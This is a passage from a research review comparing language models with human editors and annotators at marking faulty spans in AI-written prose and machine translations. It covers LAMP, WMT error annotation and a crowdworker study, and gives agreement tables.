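The 18 writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, or about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. Most edits (74%) replaced text, while 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added to it. The mix of edits was similar for all three models' paragraphs.

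Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, while the others made 6.0 and 6.3. They also disagreed about how to edit the same phrase, such as a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer called this a cliché and shortened it to "The numbers stared back", while another called it redundant exposition and deleted it. Both labels are reasonable, since a stock comparison often repeats what the reader already knows.

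### Finding the same spans

For the detection test, the researchers gave the three models a paragraph, a short definition of each category, and two, five or 25 paragraphs that writers had marked. The models had to quote each faulty span exactly, avoid overlaps and choose one category per span. The researchers computed character-level precision twice, once ignoring the categories and once counting overlapping text only where the categories matched.

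| Compared with a writer's marks | Precision, any category | Precision, same category |
|---|---|---|
| Another writer | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, five examples | 0.45 | 0.21 |

Going from two examples to five helped slightly. With 25, Llama's precision fell to 0.38 and the other two models did no better than with five.

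These scores look much better than GPT-5's 0.14 on slop, but LAMP's writers marked far more of each text. Eight spans in a 205-word paragraph would cover about a fifth of it if they averaged five words and almost two-fifths if they averaged ten, so marking text at random would give a precision of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The models' 0.46 and the writers' 0.57 are probably better than chance, but by less than they appear. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out recall because models tend to mark too much and recall does not penalise this, so the scores do not show how many of the writers' edits the models missed.

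The models fell short mainly in finding the spans. When a model marked the same words as a writer, it named the fault about as consistently as a second writer did. The categories matched on 40% of the overlapping text for two writers, 46% for Claude and 39% for GPT-4o (the second column divided by the first). Categories picked at random, in the proportions the writers used, would match about a fifth of the time.

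The researchers also tested whether better detection led to better editing. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the model's original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. In half the cases the model rewrote spans a writer had marked, and in the other half it rewrote spans it had found itself. On average, the writers' edits ranked 1.5 and the originals 2.5. The models' edits averaged 1.99 whether a writer or the model had chosen the spans.

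The equal ranks are weak evidence that the models found the right spans. If faults were spread throughout these paragraphs, simplifying almost any part of them might have helped. Rewriting randomly chosen spans would have tested this, but the study did not include that comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models' weak point was rewriting rather than detection.

### What an edit proves

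Unlike a label, which only records an objection, an edit gives other people an alternative to compare with the original. In LAMP's ranking test, writers who had not worked on a paragraph ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time. The edits therefore usually improved the paragraph as a whole, but this doesn't show that every edit helped, because one pointless change could easily go unnoticed among seven good ones.

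Writers also changed text that they considered good. After scores were adjusted for how generously each writer rated, paragraphs that scored 2 out of 10 before editing received 10.2 edits on average, and those that scored 10 received 2.4. The researchers paid the writers to edit and urged them to improve the text as they saw fit, so the writers may have felt that they weren't doing their job if they left a paragraph alone.

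Some edits also changed the story. One writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with a phrase about having time to think, and added that the character "hadn't told them her boyfriend was black". The new version is more specific, but another editor could have accepted the original, and no judge could have inferred the missing fact. Missing detail is also hard to mark because the fault is not in any particular words. The writer has to attach the addition to some phrase, and a model that detects the same gap may mark a different one.

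An editor's beliefs about who wrote a text also affect the edits. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystroke logs from 869 sessions in which people revised computer science abstracts. The researchers used 45 published abstracts and an AI-written counterpart for each, and told only some participants which kind they were editing. Among participants with at least a master's degree, those who knew an abstract was AI-written restructured less, by 16.1 percentage points, and substituted words and phrases more, by 18.8 points. A reference made from these edits would therefore depend partly on what the researchers had told the participants.

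An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), found that participants edited AI abstracts less than human ones, mainly because the AI abstracts were easier to read. Participants with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more, so the number of edits reflects the editor's training as well as the quality of the text.

Da Silva and colleagues also scored the text before and after each burst of editing, using automatic measures of qualities such as sentence structure and coherence. Weak passages improved most. In the best quarter of passages, every type of edit lowered the scores on average. Some of this would happen even if the edits were random, because a passage with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise. The measures also can't capture everything readers value. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every edited passage was flawed,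 especially in good writing.

### Turning edits into a quality score

Researchers can also use edits to train a model to judge quality without labelling pairs of texts by hand. In their next study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assumed that each edited paragraph was better than its original. They showed a model the two paragraphs in both orders and trained it to pick the edited one. They also trained it to predict the scores from 1 to 10 that the writer had given the paragraph before and after editing. They made 4,000 training examples from 1,000 edited paragraphs in an enlarged LAMP.

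The best result came from ModernBERT-Large, a model far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. This is the kind of reward model whose scores correlated only weakly with the slop verdicts. The researchers tested it on their Writing Quality benchmark, 4,729 comparisons from five sources:

- Synthetic Mirror pairs paragraphs by celebrated *New Yorker* authors with AI imitations.
- The LAMP test set compares original, model-edited and writer-edited paragraphs, using writers' rankings.
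- Art or Artifice uses experts' rankings of human and AI short stories.
- Style Mimic pairs award-winning authors with creative writing students who imitated them.
- LM Arena uses votes by members of the public on AI answers.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge picked the reference answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | LAMP | Art or Artifice | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
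|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 99.8 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100.0 | 56.5 | 72.6 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 54.9 | 47.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 7.5 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

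Most general-purpose models did worse than random on LAMP, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe them as close to random. GPT-4o picked the version writers preferred in only 37.8% of comparisons. Reversing all its answers would have given 62.2%, so it could evidently tell many of the versions apart but tended to prefer the ones writers ranked lower. Reasoning models did little better, with o3 at 41.4%.

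The trained reward model's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. It did worse than o3 on Art or Artifice and LM Arena, and matched it on Style Mimic. Synthetic Mirror is a poor test of judgement about prose, because a judge can get every answer right by recognising which text is AI-written, as Pangram did. On LAMP, where the texts all began as AI writing, Pangram scored only 56.5%. The reward model's 72.6% there is better evidence that it had learned something about what writers improve, though the edits and rankings came from the same small group of writers.

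Nine professional writers then ranked 100 sets of new paragraphs. Each set contained a first draft, a randomly chosen revision by a model, and whichever of 20 revisions the reward model scored highest. First drafts had an average rank of 2.26, random revisions 2.09, and top-scoring revisions 1.58 (lower is better), so revising helped a little and selecting among many revisions helped considerably more.

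The reward model is much less useful for judging one marked passage. When the researchers applied the writers' LAMP edits one at a time, each edit raised the median score by about 0.2. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring of two paragraphs only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The scores can therefore help someone choose between substantially different drafts, but a typical single edit changes the scores too little to show an improvement.

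### Telling good suggestions from poor ones

A model can also comment on a text by suggesting changes, such as using the active voice more often or adding a section on cooking outdoors. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to generate suggestions for 22 documents. About ten people reviewed each of 300 suggestions and chose the ones they thought would improve the document. The models then had to decide which suggestions were good.

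All three models did this poorly, even when a suggestion needed approval from only half of the raters to count as good. Worked examples helped GPT-4o and Claude, while Gemini's results changed little with the prompt. F1 fell further as the required level of approval rose, but this was partly because fewer suggestions then counted as good. A judge that accepted every suggestion would have an F1 of 0.67 if half were good and 0.33 if a fifth were. The raters also differed greatly in how many suggestions they accepted, so no filter could have satisfied all of them.

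Models also proposed different kinds of changes from human editors. The models' suggestions most often began with verbs such as "add" and "include", while the editors often wanted to remove, rewrite or replace text. One editor, for example, suggested condensing two paragraphs of a guide to backpacking food. When the researchers applied the models' suggestions over ten rounds, readers rated revisions with larger insertions lower and those with larger deletions higher. Claude carried out its suggestions most accurately but added the most text, and readers rated its revisions lowest.

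This seems to conflict with the slop study, in which o3-mini flagged padding more often than any other fault. The difference may arise because models readily identify wordiness when asked for faults but tend to suggest more material when asked for improvements. Gooding and colleagues also selected suggestions to be as varied as possible, so their sample probably contains more odd ones than a user would normally see.

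### Newer models and other readers

In work published in 2026, Da Silva and colleagues tested newer models on a related task by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit the same 90 abstracts that people had revised. Given a rubric describing the quality measures, the models raised the weaker half of the abstracts from the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. The stronger half mostly did not improve, and its coherence fell. The automatic measures deserve the same caution for the models' edits as for the human editors' revisions.

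When asked to improve only the passage that a person had edited, the models often changed the surrounding sentences too. An explicit limit on the size of the change reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it, and it made the edits less effective on the weakest abstracts. The sentences these models change are therefore an unreliable guide to where the flaws are.

Professional writers and ordinary readers can also disagree about which prose is better. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers competed with three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both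 conditions. A model that leaves one of LAMP's clichés unmarked may therefore be missing something that a professional writer would change but many ordinary readers might not.

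## Errors in translations

Anyone who reads both languages can check a translated sentence against the original, so many translation errors are easier to confirm than clichés or padding. Researchers have been marking translation errors span by span for longer than any other kind of defect, largely through WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Its organisers collect human marks on the output of competing translation systems, then run a second contest that scores automatic judges on how well they reproduce those marks. Two or three people have often marked the same text, so a judge's score can be compared with how well one person reproduces another's marks.

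### Two marking schemes

Most human annotations of translations follow one of two schemes. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator highlights each error and gives it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar. In the guidelines for Almaghout and colleagues' study at Apple, a major error changes the meaning significantly and may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error leaves the meaning intact, but the reader would notice it or find the text less clear. The score is calculated from these annotations. Under the rules WMT (2025) published for its contest, a major error subtracts 5 points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

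The organisers' report on that contest, by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" Suppose an annotator marks "Spanish" as a major mistranslation, "I" as a minor one and the exclamation mark as a punctuation error:

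MQM score = −(5 + 1 + 0.1) = −6.1

A second annotator who marks the same three spans but rates "I" as a major error would give a score of −10.1, so scores can differ widely between people who agree on the location of every error. The scale also has no minimum score. Six major errors score −30, whereas an untranslated segment gets a fixed −25, so a long, badly translated paragraph can score below an untranslated one.

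Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories. The annotator marks each error span as major or minor, then sets a score for the translation on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In the organisers' illustration, the Italian example gets a score of 25. Because annotators choose the score directly, two of them can mark different words and still agree on how good the translation is.

### The Apple study

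Almaghout and colleagues tested models on both schemes, using three collections of translations. The WMT23 collection contains English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, which annotators marked under MQM in three independent rounds. From WMT25, the researchers used translations in 14 language pairs, marked under ESA. The third collection is their own and unpublished. It contains passages from web pages in 70 language pairs, which they had professional annotators mark twice under MQM. Most of the texts are at least a paragraph long. The English originals in WMT23, for example, average 144 words.

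The four judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each received an adapted version of the annotators' guidelines without worked examples, which had not improved agreement. The researchers switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, set it to low for GPT-OSS and left Gemini on its default setting. All four models were much weaker than the strongest ones available when the study appeared in October 2026.

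The table gives the F1 between two rounds of human marking, and the range of F1 across the four models, each compared with the human rounds. For major and minor errors, a match counts only if both sides chose the same severity.

| | WMT23, humans | WMT23, models | WMT25, humans | WMT25, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Character overlap | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
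| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Texts without errors | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.47 | 0.05–0.37 |

On WMT23, the models scored fairly close to the humans, who did not agree closely with each other. Gemini nearly matched the humans even when scored by character, with 0.39 against their 0.43. On WMT25, the models' character-level scores were less than half the human score.

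Human F1 on WMT25 barely drops between the lenient measure (0.45) and the strict one (0.43), which is odd because two people who notice the same error seldom highlight exactly the same characters. This is probably because annotators in several of these languages often marked an entire text as wrong, and two marks that cover a whole text match exactly. The human figure may also be too high because, as Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, nothing guarantees that different people produced the two WMT25 rounds. An annotator who marks a text twice will probably agree with the first attempt more than a different annotator would.

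### Major, minor and rare errors

On WMT23, three of the four models found major errors almost as well as a second human, with F1 scores of 0.41 to 0.43 against the human's 0.45. For minor errors, the best model reached only about half the human score. Almaghout and colleagues conclude that models have particular trouble with subtle errors. They consider this serious because comparisons between good translation systems increasingly depend on minor errors.

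The other collections complicate this conclusion. On WMT25, minor errors were harder than major ones for both humans and models, but the best models reached about 70% of the human figure for each kind. On the 70-pair collection, humans agreed less about major errors (0.20) than about minor ones (0.27). Gemini scored 0.24 on major errors, higher than the humans, but the models scored only 0.15 to 0.19 on minor errors. Some of that shortfall may arise because a model that finds a minor error but labels it major gets no credit under either heading. The published figures do not separate these cases from errors the model missed.

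Results also varied widely by category. On mistranslation, the most common category, the models scored 0.32 to 0.37 on WMT23 and the humans 0.37. The models differed more on omissions, from 0.06 for DeepSeek to 0.30 for Gemini, while the humans scored 0.36. On punctuation, the humans scored 0.28 and no model scored above 0.06. Punctuation errors hardly affect an MQM score, but a proofreader would want them marked.

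For the rarest categories the models often scored zero. On WMT23 none of them matched a human mark for currency format, but the humans managed only 0.04 with each other, so that zero is weak evidence about the models. The 70-pair collection provides a better test, because the humans agreed reasonably well on several rare categories:

| Category | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Date format | 0.25 | 0.08–0.13 |
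| Currency format | 0.23 | 0.04–0.12 |
| Time format | 0.22 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Untranslated text | 0.21 | 0.08–0.10 |

Almaghout and colleagues suggest that models have seen too few examples of such errors in training. The models may also have detected some of these errors but assigned them to a broader category. With more than 20 categories to choose from, they could easily label a wrongly formatted date as a mistranslation.

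### The wrong kind of Arabic

The models failed most clearly on a defect that people found easy to identify. One WMT25 task was to translate English into Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. The ESA instructions told annotators that if a translation was in the wrong language or variety, they should "mark it fully and assign it 0". The human annotators did so consistently, and Krippendorff's alpha for their scores was above 0.90 in every type of text. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because they were accurate translations into the wrong variety, and alpha between models and humans was negative.

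Lavie and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger group of judges. They defined a translation as catastrophic if an annotator scored it below 10, and chose for each judge the cut-off score that best separated catastrophic translations from the rest. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human reached an F1 of 98%, GPT-4.1 84% and Claude 4 77%. If 61% of the translations were catastrophic, a judge that labelled every translation catastrophic would have an F1 of 76%, with a precision of 61% and a recall of 100%. No judge scored below 76% and many scored exactly that, so Claude 4 did barely better than a judge that rejected everything.

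Some systems also translated into Serbian using the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. The second human reached 86% on these cases, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 reached about 74%. A few lines of code could detect the wrong alphabet, and asking the models separately which variety of Arabic a text uses might catch many of the Egyptian failures. Neither study asked that question by itself, so it is unclear whether the models failed to recognise the variety or recognised it and ignored the rule.

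### Where models matched or beat people

Almaghout and colleagues also measured agreement on whole-text scores by replacing one human with a model. On the 70-pair collection, groups that included Gemini agreed significantly better than the humans alone in 25 language pairs and significantly worse in seven. GPT-OSS did better in 25 and worse in 11, Qwen better in 10 and worse in 18, and DeepSeek better in three and worse in 55. On WMT25, which the researchers divided into 44 combinations of language pair and text type, Gemini did better in eight, four of them with literary texts, and worse in 20.

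These successes came mostly where the humans agreed least. Of Gemini's 25 favourable pairs, 20 were among the 32 that did not involve English, many of them between languages for which the humans' agreement was especially low. The comparison is misleading when one round of human marking is poor. Suppose a careful annotator and a careless one have an alpha of 0 with each other, and a model has an alpha of 0.40 with the first and 0.10 with the second. The model's average of 0.25 is higher than the human agreement of 0, even though the model may be worse than the careful annotator.

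Something like this may have happened in translations from English into Hindi and Thai. Alpha between the two human rounds was near zero or negative, while Gemini agreed with one round far better than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one of the rounds was faulty and propose using models to flag such problems. They warn against treating a model as a substitute for annotators just because it beats an unreliable human baseline. In nearly all language pairs, alpha was below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, both between humans and between humans and models.

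Gemini also matched the humans on MQM scores for Chinese-to-English translations in WMT23, but those annotations have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. The 70-pair collection has never been public, so its results do not have this problem.

### The WMT25 contest

Apple's judges were general-purpose models with a single prompt, while the teams in the WMT25 contest built systems specifically to find translation errors. GemSpanEval, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, had the best average. They fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 on human marks from earlier WMT contests. When a phrase flagged as faulty occurs more than once, the system also quotes some of the surrounding words to show which occurrence contains the error.

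GemSpanEval's average character-level F1 was 13.47%, with half credit for an error marked at the wrong severity. Lavie and colleagues give 47.48% for a second human annotator. However, their own figures for the 14 language pairs with a second annotator average 40.0%, and GemSpanEval's average for those pairs is 13.0%. The results for individual pairs vary enormously:

| Translation | Second human | Best automatic system |
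|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 93.4% | 35.4% |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.0% | 20.6% |
| English to Icelandic | 38.2% | 28.7% |
| English to Ukrainian | 36.9% | 9.0% |
| English to Italian | 30.6% | 11.9% |
| English to Chinese | 12.3% | 8.9% |
| English to Japanese | 12.0% | 10.1% |

The high human figures come from languages in which annotators often marked whole segments, because the text was in the wrong variety or script or, in Maasai, because the translation was often invented. Without Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, the second annotator averages 27.1% and GemSpanEval 10.1%, which narrows the gap from 27 points to 17. In Chinese and Japanese, an automatic system agreed with the first annotator almost as well as the second annotator did, because the two annotators mostly marked different text.

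### What the scoring rule changes

Perrella and colleagues rescored the contest systems for the two language pairs marked under MQM, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Their measure pairs each error the judge marked with at most one error in the reference, gives partial credit for overlapping characters, and counts every error equally regardless of length. The official score counted characters, so one mark over a whole paragraph could outweigh dozens of marks on single words.

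The change reversed the results for AIP, a system that used OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. By the official measure, AIP's main entry had an average precision of about 7% and a recall of 34% on these two pairs. Under the new measure, precision was 35% and recall 10%. AIP seems to have marked few errors, usually in roughly the right places, along with some very long stretches of text that made up most of the characters it marked. A user relying on the official figures would expect AIP to mark too much text, but the new figures suggest that it misses most errors.

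The averaging method also affects the scores. Averaging text by text, as the slop study did for its editors, gives a judge a perfect score for every flawless translation in which it marks no errors. This can distort results. When Perrella and colleagues deleted judges' error marks at random, the judges' averages rose. The same effect may help explain why AIP had by far the best score in the contest when the organisers averaged by text, at 30.33% against 13.53% for GemSpanEval. The second human scored 71.60% by that method.

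Perrella and colleagues then compared newer models with people on translations that three different annotators had marked. They used one set of human marks as the reference and scored the other two sets and the models' marks against it in the same way.

| F1 | English–German, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2022 | English–German, 2023 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
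| Second human | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

This is the fairest comparison between people and models in the translation studies, and it shows a much smaller gap than the WMT25 averages do. The best models match the humans on the two pairs that involve Chinese and trail them by 5 to 13 points on English to German. The human scores are also low, at 0.28 to 0.44.

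Proietti and colleagues had earlier found that automatic judges consistently matched or surpassed people at scoring whole texts on these same translations. Perrella and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A judge that misses a real major error and marks a false one elsewhere still gives the text the right MQM score, even though it is wrong about both passages. Accurate scores are therefore weak evidence that a judge marks errors in the right places.

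Training on human marks has had mixed results. GemSpanEval was trained on several years of WMT annotations, but Qwen3 235B, with only a prompt, scored slightly higher on the two MQM pairs under the new measure (0.22 against 0.20). Kocmi, Berard and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere found in *North Small Translate* that training an error detector on human labels alone barely improved on their baseline. They suspect that the human labels were inconsistent, and they trained on marks from a strong model instead. This may make the detector more consistent, but it will also learn to miss the errors that the strong model misses, possibly including use of the wrong variety of Arabic.

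### Whether reasoning helps

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether working through intermediate steps helps models check translations. They used DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B and two smaller reasoning models. The models marked errors in WMT24 translations under MQM, and a fixed rule turned the marks into scores. They then measured how well the scores reproduced the experts' ranking of translation systems, and how often the scores matched the experts' judgment of which of two translations of the same text was better.

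Averaged over both measures and three language pairs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.8% and QwQ 68.3%. xCOMET, a smaller model trained on human marks, scored 71.9%, and BLEU, an old formula that counts words shared with a reference translation, scored 58.9%. Reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts in nearly half of the settings. How much the models reasoned was mostly unrelated to how difficult a translation was to judge. They also reported errors in translations that the experts considered flawless.

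The researchers improved the models by training them on about 12,000 examples built from human marks. Each example lists the errors and their severities and adds up the penalties. QwQ's score rose to 72.2%, and the smallest model's rose from 61.1% to 69.8%. Their reasoning also became about 35 times shorter, which cut QwQ's time for 1,000 English-to-German translations from 12 minutes to 40 seconds. Most of the gain came from scores closer to the human ones, particularly for flawless translations, so the models had apparently learned not to mark errors where there were none. The largest remaining disagreements with the experts involved minor errors, especially minor mistranslations.

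Some of these percentages are poor measures of how well a judge compares translations. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro and BLEU all scored exactly 68.0% at choosing the better of two English-to-Spanish translations. The measure lets a judge treat small differences in score as ties, and a judge that called every pair a tie would probably get 68.0%. According to Perrella and colleagues, annotators had found no errors in 77% of these translations, so most pairs had no difference in errors for a judge to find.

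Zhan and colleagues tested scores rather than error locations, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps a model find the faulty words, and the other evidence is thin. AIP used reasoning models and still missed most of the errors under Perrella and colleagues' measure. GPT-OSS, for which Apple's researchers left some reasoning on, did not consistently beat the models without reasoning. All these reasoning models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of these studies compared the spans that the same recent model marked with reasoning on and off.

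### WMT26

For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) adopted Perrella and colleagues' measure but changed it so that a minor error counts a quarter as much as a major one. The contest covered 21 language pairs and added a separate task of recognising texts without errors. The organisers planned to include newer general-purpose models for comparison, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The programme of the October conference, *WMT26*, lists their report under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This refers to a comparison between automatic judges, and a small model can match a large one even if both perform well below a second human.

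*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tried to make the judge's task easier by splitting it into three separate checks, all done by GPT-4.1 mini. The model checked accuracy using the original and the translation, fluency using the translation alone, and consistency of names and terms using the whole translated document. The consistency check changed about 10% of scores but left the ranking of translation systems almost unchanged. The model struggled to track recurring names in long documents, and in languages with many word endings it often mistook an ordinary change of case or gender for an inconsistency. People find this category difficult too. On Apple's WMT23 data, human annotators agreed on inconsistencies at an F1 of only 0.08.

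Kim and colleagues wrote before the organisers released the human marks, so they could not measure the judge's accuracy, but their ranking of translation systems gives a reason to doubt it. Translations that people had made by correcting machine output had the best average rank, 1.3, while those that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind several machine systems. The corrected translations may have been more polished. Kim and colleagues also consider it possible that the judge penalises translators who depart from the structure of the original, in which case it would mark some deliberate choices that a human editor would keep.

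## Models beside skilled crowdworkers on three marking tasks

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, ten researchers led by Zdeněk Kasner of Charles University in Prague compared six models with people on three marking tasks, including translation errors. They also checked a sample of the models' and the people's marks by hand. Unlike an agreement score, this check can show which side is right when a model and a person disagree.

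### The tasks, the people and the models

The new texts were short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that four language models wrote from structured data such as a table of temperatures. Annotators marked statements that contradicted the data, could not be checked against it or gave a misleading impression. They also marked incoherent, repetitive or otherwise faulty passages.

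The researchers recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to mark 1,200 of these texts. Candidates needed English as a first language and a strong record on the recruitment site, and then took a test on five texts. Of the 230 who took it, 50 qualified by matching the researchers' own marks at an F1 above 0.5, and 45 accepted the work. Of the 1,200 texts, 475 were marked by two crowdworkers.

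The crowdworkers did only this task. For translation, the researchers used marks that professional translators had made on 2,854 translations from WMT's 2024 contest. For propaganda, they used 100 news articles in which experts had marked 18 techniques, such as loaded language, appeals to fear and whataboutism.

Three of the six models were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 70B, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The others were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All date from early 2025 or before. Llama and GPT-4o had also written some of the texts they judged.

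### What the prompt changed

The researchers first tried five prompts on 84 generated texts that they had marked themselves. The basic prompt contained the crowdworkers' guidelines and asked for a short reason before each quoted passage.

| Prompt | Llama, F1 | Llama, marks per text | DeepSeek, F1 | DeepSeek, marks per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Without detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
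| Without reasons | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| With step-by-step thinking | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| With five worked examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |

Llama's F1 nearly halved here without detailed instructions, whereas such instructions added almost nothing to GPT-4 Turbo's scores in Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment. The difference may arise because many of the guidelines here cover what to leave unmarked, such as subjective statements, rounded temperatures and anything the annotator is unsure about. Both models marked more without this advice.

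Asking Llama to think step by step had the opposite effect. It often identified an error, then gave an argument in the text's favour and left the error unmarked. Worked examples improved Llama's results but worsened DeepSeek's, so the researchers used the basic prompt for the main comparison.

### Agreement with people

The researchers computed F1 with partial credit for partial overlap, once counting overlap only between marks in the same category and once ignoring categories. They also used gamma, a chance-corrected measure that finds the best pairing between two sets of marks and scores how closely the pairs match in position and category. Gamma is 1 for identical marks and can be negative. Unlike F1, it gives some credit to marks that are close together but don't overlap.

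Gamma is undefined when either side leaves a text unmarked. For those texts the researchers used a separate score, 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of marks the other side made. A text scores 1 if neither side marked it, and 0.25 if one side made three marks and the other made none.

The table gives F1 with matching categories, followed in brackets by F1 with categories ignored.

| Model | Generated texts | Translations | Propaganda |
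|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.33 (0.46) | 0.16 (0.28) | 0.09 (0.25) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.45) | 0.26 (0.37) | 0.10 (0.26) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 (0.46) | 0.17 (0.30) | 0.14 (0.34) |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 (0.39) | 0.17 (0.26) | 0.07 (0.21) |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 (0.35) | 0.16 (0.27) | 0.05 (0.17) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 (0.38) | 0.16 (0.26) | 0.07 (0.23) |

DeepSeek-R1 70B is Llama 3.3 70B with added training in reasoning, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of that training. The training raised F1 on the generated texts, where finding an error often means comparing numbers, but made almost no difference on the other tasks.

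Models had 18 propaganda techniques to choose from, and they often marked the same words as the experts but named a different technique. For example, o3-mini's precision was 0.41 when only the location had to match and 0.15 when the technique had to match too.

Some models also adjusted poorly to how much there was to mark. GPT-4o made an average of 1.7 marks per translation (26 words on average), 1.9 per generated text (118 words) and 2.4 per news article (914 words), while the human annotators made 0.7, 2.5 and 14.2. GPT-4o therefore marked too much in short, mostly correct translations and far too little in long propaganda articles. Gemini came closer to the human numbers, with 0.8, 2.1 and 18.5. In the slop study, GPT-5 similarly returned one or two passages per article for every kind of fault.

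The final version of *LLMs as Span Annotators*, published in March 2026, has no human baseline for translations or propaganda. In an earlier version, the crowdworkers who marked the generated texts agreed with one another at an F1 of 0.13, or 0.21 with categories ignored. The models' F1 scores were slightly lower in that version than in the final one, but every model still agreed with the crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another. When agreement was measured by gamma, only o3-mini exceeded the crowdworkers' agreement with one another, scoring 0.27 against their 0.25.

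This is a low standard. Seven of the researchers marked the same 12 generated texts and agreed at an F1 of 0.44, with a gamma of 0.40. Against the researchers' marks on the 84 texts used to compare prompts, Llama scored 0.20 and DeepSeek 0.25 with the basic prompt. The two sets of texts differ and the stronger models were not in that test, but the results suggest that a model can match crowdworkers and still do much worse than careful annotators.

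The crowdworkers may also have been less skilled than their test results suggested. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers more closely than the researchers agreed with one another on average. The test had only five texts, so some of the 50 probably passed partly by luck.

### Whether the marks were correct

The researchers manually checked 18 of each model's marks from the generated texts and 18 from the propaganda articles, with equal numbers from each category. They judged whether each mark identified a real instance of its category. A mark could also be partly correct, or point to a real problem under the wrong category.

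| | Correct | Partly correct or wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated texts, reasoning models | 33 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
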